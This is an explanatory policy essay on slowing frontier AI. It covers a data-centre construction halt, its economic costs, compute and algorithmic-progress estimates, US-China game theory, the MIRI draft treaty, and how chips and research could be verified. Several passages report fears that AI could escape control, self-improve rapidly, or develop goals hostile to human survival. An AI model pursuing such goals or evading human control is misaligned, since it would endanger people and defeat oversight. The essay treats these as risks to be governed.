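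The SPEED Act, a permitting bill that the House passed in December 2025, would shorten federal environmental reviews and make them harder to challenge in court. It could help a data centre that needed a federal permit or a new power line across federal land. It would not override a county's zoning decision or a state's refusal to issue its own permits. A later act of Congress could also halt a project that the SPEED Act had helped.

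### The cost of stopping funded projects

At the start of November, Barkin and her colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 across their top 20 states, or roughly 25 gigawatts, was already under construction. Epoch's cost estimates for New Albany and Omaha work out at about $26 million and $38 million a megawatt. At those prices, the projects would cost between $660 billion and $960 billion in total. Their owners have not yet spent all of this, but many have borrowed money or promised to pay for equipment.

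Developers would still owe those debts during a halt. A developer that had borrowed $10 billion at 7 per cent would owe $700 million a year in interest on a building that earned nothing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also put the value of lease contracts signed in 2026, up to October, at $1.3 trillion. If a building never opened, its tenants and landlord would argue over who bears the loss, and the outcome would depend on the wording of each contract.

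Chips would be particularly hard to resell. Installing them in another American AI data centre would break the rule on upgrades, and the export ban would prevent most sales abroad. They would also lose value in storage as newer models appeared. Utilities might have built power lines and substations for data centres that could no longer open. Unless the owners of those data centres had agreed to pay anyway, a regulator could pass some of the cost on to households. That would raise household electricity bills, which are the reason many people support a halt.

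Congress could avoid many of these losses by letting developers finish projects already under construction. This exemption would also weaken the claims for compensation, but it would cover about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027, so the halt would mainly affect data centres due in 2028 and later.

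## How much a construction halt would slow AI

Even a perfectly enforced halt would only stop companies from adding machines. AI also advances because researchers get more out of existing machines, and lately better methods have contributed more than new hardware. With plausible assumptions, two years of normal progress would take about two and a half to five years under a halt, and AI systems could keep improving AI systems during that time.

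### How fast chips and methods are improving

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It rates each chip by how many simple calculations it can do per second compared with an Nvidia H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and growth could pick up again because the present rate may partly reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

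The figure of 2.5 is for new chips, but the total in use has grown at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Memory and links matter when a model writes long answers, and newer chips are much better at both. A halt that also banned chip replacement, as the Sanders bill probably would, would also stop the growth that comes from swapping old chips for better ones.

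*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching a given level of ability each year takes a sixth of the compute it took the year before. The paper puts results from many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Other estimates differ a lot. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and calculates a 16-fold to 60-fold annual gain for more recent models. The higher range measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, and matching an ability is easier than advancing the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" because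 they depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December

Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had mostly guessed more. Jared Kaplan disclosed the figure on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and wrote that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in ability.

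The limit of 10^26 operations includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. In the same online discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the limit applies only to "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a Claude model at the limit used only about five times as much and is far more capable. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of tests.

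A construction halt would do little to prevent training runs of 10^26 operations. The hypothetical company with 100,000 chips described earlier could complete one in about a month, for about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate, so such a run would account for less than 2 per cent of that. Most of the money must go on other things, such as experiments, agents and customers, and a shortage of machines would affect those first. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

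Methods may now be improving faster than sixfold a year. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Either more compute or better methods can lower loss, and the data do not separate the two. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that AI's growing role in algorithm research could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

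### Two years of progress with no new machines

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that doubles its chips and finds methods three times as efficient has six times as much effective compute as before.

Suppose physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods raise efficiency sixfold a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year and 225-fold over two years. Growth of 15-fold is about 3.9 doublings, of which better methods supply about 2.6.

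If a halt freezes physical compute on its first day but methods keep improving efficiency sixfold a year, effective compute reaches 225 times its starting level in ln 225 / ln 6, or about 3.0 years, which is one year later than without the halt. If the shortage of machines also makes research harder, so that efficiency grows only threefold a year, reaching that level takes ln 225 / ln 3, or about 4.9 years, a delay of nearly three years.

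The number 225 is a convenient reference point and does not correspond to any particular ability. The delay grows in proportion to the length of the halt. In the first case, developers lose one year of progress for every three years of halt.

The table changes the first case in one way at a time.

| Change to the first case | Growth in effective compute over two years without a halt | Years to reach the same level with a halt |
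|---|---|---|
| None: compute freezes and methods improve sixfold a year | 225 | 3.0 |
| The halt slows methods to threefold a year | 225 | 4.9 |
| Unfinished projects are exempt, so compute grows normally for another year | 225 | 2.5 |
| Owners may replace old chips, so compute grows 1.6-fold a year | 225 | 2.4 |
| The company's compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year | 576 | 3.5 |
| Methods improve only threefold a year, with or without a halt | 56 | 3.7 |
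| Methods improve 36-fold a year, with or without a halt | 8,100 | 2.5 |

The exemption for unfinished projects would halve the delay. Replacing chips would weaken the halt even more. Epoch's projection for Google's Omaha site implies that computing power per megawatt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year.

The fourfold row may describe the leading companies better than the 2.5-fold average. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A company growing this fast would lose more from a halt than one growing at the average rate.

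The last row is an example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI doubles the usual pace at which methods improve and efficiency grows sixfold every six months. Developers then depend less on new chips, and the halt delays them by only about six months. This is a problem for people who support a halt mainly because they fear an intelligence explosion, since the delay is shortest if that fear is justified.

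All of these figures are calculated as if a sixfold gain in efficiency were worth as much as six times as many chips. But some abilities may need very large models however good the methods are, and a halt would delay those abilities for longer. Efficiency could also start to grow more slowly. In Patel's September discussion, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the AI company Baseten, says much depends on how far today's designs are from the best that a chip could run. If they are already close, a halt would eventually stop most progress. The calculation also leaves out companies that move their experiments abroad.

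### Whether research can advance on a fixed stock of chips

The biggest difference in the table, between 3.0 and 4.9 years, depends on how much research slows when it cannot get more compute. Suppose a project takes one month of thinking and one month of experiments. If an AI system could do the thinking instantly, the project would still take a month, so research would go only twice as fast. On this view, experiments set a firm limit on the speed of research, and a halt would keep that limit in place.

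The opposite view is that better thinking can replace some experiments. A good researcher can rule out a bad idea without testing it, or design a small test that gives the same answer as a large one. In TasteVal, the amount of experimental compute that models needed fell, which supports this view. Epoch's test is evidence against it, because the models had plenty of chip time and still could not invent a good method.

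Economists describe the two views with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. If the inputs are complements, the scarcer one limits the output. If they are substitutes, more of one can make up for less of the other. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted such formulas to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute looked like a substitute for researchers when they measured it by the total available for research, but like a complement when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of the largest models. Data from four companies over ten years are not enough to decide between these two results.

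Even the second result may overstate the effect of a halt. Companies have needed more compute for large experiments partly because their largest models kept growing. If a halt also stopped the largest training runs from growing, companies could keep running the same number of full-sized experiments each year on the same chips.

A formula from the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt falls between the two extremes, making software progress proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses it to reinterpret METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. If the company expanded that compute in proportion, AI's share of the speed-up falls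 below 50 per cent. Tadepalli infers this expansion from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If the argument is right, restricting research compute would slow AI more than METR's figure suggests.

The same formula provides a check on the assumption that a halt would cut efficiency gains to threefold a year. If research labour and research compute have both been growing 2.5-fold a year, and this growth has produced the sixfold gains, then freezing compute removes 45 per cent of the growth in research effort, measured in doublings. If efficiency grows in proportion to effort, it then rises by a factor of 6^0.55, or about 2.7, a year, and two years of normal progress take about 5.5 years. Threefold is therefore a reasonable guess as long as research labour keeps growing at its old rate.

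AI agents supply more and more of the research labour, which may shorten the delay caused by a construction halt. To make up for the frozen compute, research labour would have to grow by 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3-fold a year, which is more than hiring people could achieve. But if better methods also cut the compute needed to run each agent six-fold every year, the same chips could supply six times as much AI labour each year. Methods would then improve about as fast as before, and the delay would be closer to one year than to three. The formula can therefore support either estimate, depending on how much of the research AI can do.

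A construction halt would also change the condition for an intelligence explosion. If compute can grow with everything else, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If compute is frozen, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite run from 1.2 to 1.9. If those estimates count compute as part of research effort, only the top of the range still gives an explosion. At lower values, AI systems would keep improving their successors, but more and more slowly. This is probably the best technical argument for a halt, though it depends heavily on the exponent of 0.55, which nobody has measured well.

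Estimates of r may also be too high for a period when training runs stop growing. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, so researchers would get less out of them under a halt. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced increases with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a comparable model from Meta took 31 million on more powerful chips, but the most useful of the new methods behind that saving work best at large scale.

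Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks measured efficiency gains need only a small correction for scale. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen about threefold. If the company tried the new methods with only 10^25 operations, it might measure a 2.5-fold gain.

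A correction of that size would reduce r by about 17 per cent. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 1.0 to 1.6, which is still high enough for acceleration if compute is not a bottleneck, but below the 1.8 needed if it is. Davidson wants AI companies to publish measurements that would replace his invented numbers. They could take these measurements fairly cheaply by training models with their newest methods at last year's scale.

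### Moving chips from customers to research

A company that cannot buy more chips can still move some from serving customers to running experiments. The invented company with 100,000 chips uses 35,000 to serve customers and 15,000 for experiments. If its experiments would normally have grown 2.5-fold in a year, it would need another 22,500 chips for them, almost two-thirds of those that serve customers. Moving all 35,000 would keep its experiments growing at the normal rate for about 16 months.

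Moving chips from serving customers to research would be expensive. In the interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), the founder of SemiAnalysis says that a megawatt of computing costs about $10–15 million and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. If these are annual figures, moving 22,500 chips, which need about 45 megawatts, would give up more than $2 billion a year in revenue. A halt would probably increase that loss by raising prices, since demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Higher prices would give a company a reason to keep serving its customers. But a company that expected self-improvement to give it a lasting lead might accept the loss, and the interview describes leading companies as shifting compute towards research even without a halt.

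The leading companies could also rent chips that others now use. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to or serves other users, and OpenAI and Anthropic can often afford to pay more for it. Dylan Patel estimates that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for these two companies. If they had a third of all existing chips and rented the rest, their compute would triple, which equals about 14 months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Much of the halt's burden would then fall on hospitals, universities and smaller developers, while frontier research kept growing.

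Congress could prevent some of this by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such limits to slow AI without stopping construction. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while customers get 51 per cent. The company would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

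Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if the company tried to cheat. But adding such a limit to a construction halt would require examining what the chips are doing, which a halt alone mostly avoids.

### What happens when the halt ends

Chip factories could keep working during a construction halt. If they kept to the present trend for two years, they would make enough chips to raise the world's computing power 6.25-fold. Meanwhile, sixfold annual gains would make methods 36 times as efficient. If owners could switch on all the stored chips the day the halt ended, effective compute would jump from 36 to 225 times its starting level, the same level it would have reached without a halt. Regulators would face two years of hardware growth at once, with no time to see what models of intermediate size could do.

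A leap that large is unlikely because companies would first have to build data centres to house the chips, so most of the new computing power would arrive gradually. Manufacturers also would not spend years making chips that nobody could install. Chip production already depends on a limited supply of fast memory, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). During a halt, memory makers could sell to other industries instead. If chip makers cut production during the halt, they would need time to expand it again, which would prolong the delay.

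The danger is greater for a short halt, since manufacturers might expect it to end soon and keep producing chips. Li and Bye estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Even a small fraction of those agents would greatly expand a company's research staff if they came online within a few weeks.

During a halt, researchers might also accumulate methods they expected to work better in larger training runs than they could yet try. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in one of 10^25. The first larger runs after the halt would benefit from all the accumulated methods at once.

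Ending the halt gradually would reduce both effects. Congress could, for example, limit each company's compute growth to 50% a year after the halt. At that rate, a 6.25-fold increase would take about four and a half years. The Sanders bill has no such limit, so construction could resume at full speed as soon as Congress lifted the moratorium.

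## Whether other countries would comply

An American ban on recursive self-improvement would not bind developers in China. If they carried on, the United States would lose its lead, and Chinese developers could still build the systems the ban was meant to prevent. Whether China would stop too depends largely on how dangerous its government thinks self-improvement is and on whether each country could catch the other cheating.

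### When holding back pays

A small model with invented numbers shows how these two things interact. Suppose that the country with a lead in self-improving AI gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If one or both countries race, there is a chance p of a catastrophe in which each loses 100 points. The table gives each country's expected points.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −10 − 100p; B: 10 − 100p |
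| **A races** | A: 10 − 100p; B: −10 − 100p | A: −100p; B: −100p |

If p is 5 per cent and B holds back, A gains 5 points by racing and nothing by holding back too. If B races, A still does better by racing, because it avoids falling behind. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and lose 5 points each, although they would have lost nothing by stopping together.

If p is 20 per cent, A loses 10 points by racing alone, so it would rather hold back as long as B does. But if A expects B to race, it will race too, because it would lose 30 points by holding back and only 20 by racing. This is the stag hunt that Salib describes. The game becomes a stag hunt once p passes 10 per cent, the point at which the expected harm from a catastrophe equals the value of the lead. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would mean extinction might put the loss at 1,000 points, and the threshold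 would then be 1 per cent.

Even a worried government needs some trust that its rival will hold back. With the numbers in the table, a government that puts the danger at 20 per cent should hold back if it is at least 50 per cent sure that its rival will. If it puts the danger at 12.5 per cent, it has to be at least 80 per cent sure. If it puts the danger below 10 per cent, even certainty about its rival would not justify holding back.

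The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts the risk at 20 per cent and Beijing puts it at 5, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, expecting this, will race too. Because the less worried country decides the outcome, the national-interest argument against a halt is strongest when only Americans are alarmed.

Detection can partly make up for a government's lack of fear about AI. Suppose a country that races in secret has a chance d of being caught early enough to be stopped, and then loses 10 points through sanctions. A government that puts the danger, p, at 5 per cent expects to gain from cheating only if d is below one in three. For a government that sees no danger, the threshold is one in two. The sanctions are essential because without them a country that was caught would only have to stop, so it would lose nothing by trying.

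Compliance by countries other than the United States and China also matters, but is less urgent. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### What Beijing has said about self-improvement

In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan, cited by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article does not call for a slowdown, and it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

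Chinese companies are openly interested in recursive self-improvement, which Casar and Khanna want to ban. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

China's foreign ministry has been cool towards American calls to slow down. Two days after Amodei's September essay, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to People's Daily Online's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day Guo sounded more concerned. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he wanted safeguards strengthened promptly to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He also pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework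 and said the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules.

These statements suggest that Beijing takes loss of control seriously but would resist a slowdown designed by American companies. They do not show whether Beijing thinks the danger outweighs the value of catching up, as the model requires.

### What governments have agreed so far

Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is just Trump's preferred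 name for AI. The channel could help one government warn the other about an accident, but it does not limit what either builds.

In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi promised joint guardrails at their Shenzhen meeting in November, and also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed the military agreement afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It would restrict how armies use AI, but it would not stop a company from letting an AI build its successor.

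The meeting also took place during a dispute over chips, which the leaders did not settle. Days earlier, the United States had widened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models cross certain thresholds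 of ability. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day (Stanciuc, 2026).

The call is not binding and does not mention a pause or self-improvement. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded to it with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). The published list of signatories included the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It did not include the United States or China, nor did it include Taiwan and South Korea, which make essential parts of AI chips.

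### The most detailed draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that goes far beyond anything governments have discussed. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would carry out inspections and adjust the limits.

The treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a company would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of existing models. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, but models near that level would exceed the main limit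 about a hundredfold.

Within 120 days, each country would have to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The clusters would have to be in monitored buildings, although private companies could still own them. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist would rarely own that many, and a forbidden training run on a hidden cluster just below the threshold would be very slow.

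The treaty would also restrict research, whether by people or AI systems, into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. This avoids having to define recursive self-improvement, but it would also prohibit much ordinary computer science. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

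A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in countries that had never joined, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters.

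### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse their powers to track chips and researchers. The draft's defenders reply that a race would be worse, because it might leave control of a superintelligence with ten people or fewer. That reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is fairly near, and anyone who shares Erdil's doubts would worry more about the surveillance.

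Another objection is that the chips would still exist, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training. With 100,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Sanctions would probably take longer than that to work, so other countries would have to rely on sabotage or force. The precedents in the paper include cyberattacks and air strikes on Iran and the bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Threatening to bomb data centres in China or the United States would be far more dangerous, and therefore less believable.

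The draft also seems to have a serious flaw. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is based, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

The paper's thresholds are also going out of date. Scher and colleagues set the limit of 10^24 operations slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time, to leave a margin of safety. If training methods have become six times as efficient in the year since, a run of 10^24 operations can now produce a model that would have needed 6 × 10^24 then, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 took. In that case, negotiators would have to start from a lower limit.

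The treaty's drafters say that the political will to adopt it does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. In the United States, the treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

### Following a chip from the factory to the data centre

Verification would start at the chip factory. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore count nearly all new chips at a few places and follow them through packaging, sale and installation. The table lists the steps and the state of the technology as of November 2025.

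| Step | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips at the factory | Inspectors and production records | Access to China's own growing chip industry |
| Track chips to a data centre | Serial numbers, sales records and advance notice of transfers | A shared international register |
| Find chips already sold | Locating sites with 10,000 chips or more | A reliable way to find clusters of under 1,000 |
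| Check how chips are used | Inspectors on site, cameras and power meters | A way to tell forbidden research from other work by AI agents |
| Have chips report their own work | Early designs | Protection against a government that tampers with its own chips |

Finding old chips would be harder than counting new ones. Governments could combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data and tips from employees. But a country could help its companies hide chips, and its own inspectors would be no safeguard against that. Each side would therefore use its intelligence agencies to look for sites the other had not declared.

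Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. One simple method is to put slow network cables between groups of chips. Large training runs depend on fast links, so the owner could still run existing models but could not easily train a large new one. Slow cables would do much less to stop small experiments, or the AI agents that design them.

A more ambitious method is to have the chips report their own workload. A chip could record how much work it had done and regularly save a fingerprint of the model it was training, signed with a secret key stored in the chip. The owner would declare the program and data used. Inspectors could then rerun a random part of the training on a machine they trusted and compare the fingerprints.

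This would work only if a government could not extract the key from a chip it owns. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that hardware secure enough for this would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Less secure versions might be ready within months. Until the technology matures, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or make sure the chips were switched off.

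### Why research is harder to check than chips

A ban on research would be harder to verify than a limit on chips. Chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and inspectors who find 1,000 undeclared ones have evidence of a breach. A better training method can be a few lines of code that a researcher explains to a colleague in conversation. If inspectors find one in someone's notebook, they still have to show that it concerns a forbidden subject and that the person developed it after the treaty began.

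Officials enforcing the treaty would therefore mostly monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. These measures might well expose a project with hundreds of staff, but Scher and colleagues admit that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

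Recursive self-improvement weakens this system because a few people can direct many AI agents, and the agents may not need enough chips to be noticed. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips running a model of 100 billion parameters could generate up to 32,000 fragments of text a second. That would supply about 640 agents at 50 fragments a second each, though memory limits would reduce the number in practice. A cluster too small to register could therefore run many research agents, even if it had little compute left for experiments.

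The draft relies on an assumption that now looks outdated. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would also have to control the use of models, which would be much more intrusive. METR's November estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that this automation has already begun.

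### Nuclear inspections and the ban on biological weapons

A limit on chips would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. It can do this because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be weighed by inspectors. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, and that figure changes little, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability may fall by five-sixths every year.

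Nuclear inspections have also failed. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity, and many countries accepted them. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The spread of nuclear weapons to a few more countries has not destroyed the world, but if the sponsors of a ban on superintelligence are right, one successful violation of the ban could.

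The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to a ban on research. It came into force in 1975 with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

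Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose companies' secrets and would not catch cheats, since a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. Both objections apply at least as strongly to AI research.

Arms-control negotiators have sometimes left out of a treaty what they could not verify. The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could similarly limit large clusters and training runs while leaving most research unrestricted. Such a treaty would be much easier to agree on and check, but it would barely affect algorithmic progress, which appears to be the main source of recent gains.

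### Export controls instead of an agreement

The United States could instead try to slow China without its consent. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Such controls need the cooperation of a few allies, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan.

A simple calculation suggests how much the controls can achieve. Suppose Chinese developers have methods as good as the Americans' but only a tenth of the compute, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year in both countries. China is then about ten months behind, which is within the range Amodei gives for the actual lead. If tighter controls cut China's compute to a hundredth of America's, the gap would grow to about 20 months.

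Export controls would be a poor substitute for an agreement if American companies stopped. Even if China could not add any chips, it would close a tenfold gap in about 15 months if its methods improved sixfold a year, or in about 25 months if they improved threefold. Export controls might make a temporary American pause less risky, but they could not stop China from catching up during a permanent ban.

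Chinese companies also publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and governments cannot recall those by restricting chips. Anyone can use them as research agents, including developers in countries that have not signed an agreement. Open weights do help with verification, because foreign experts can download a model and measure how good it is. If Chinese companies kept their best models secret, as American companies often do, the US government would have to guess how far behind they were.

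Export controls on AI chips can make a later agreement harder to reach. China has little reason to let foreign inspectors count its chips while the United States is trying to limit how many it can buy. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would give inspectors many more factories to watch. But the controls give the United States something to offer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar bargain in which countries that accept monitoring can keep buying AI chips and export controls apply only to countries that refuse.
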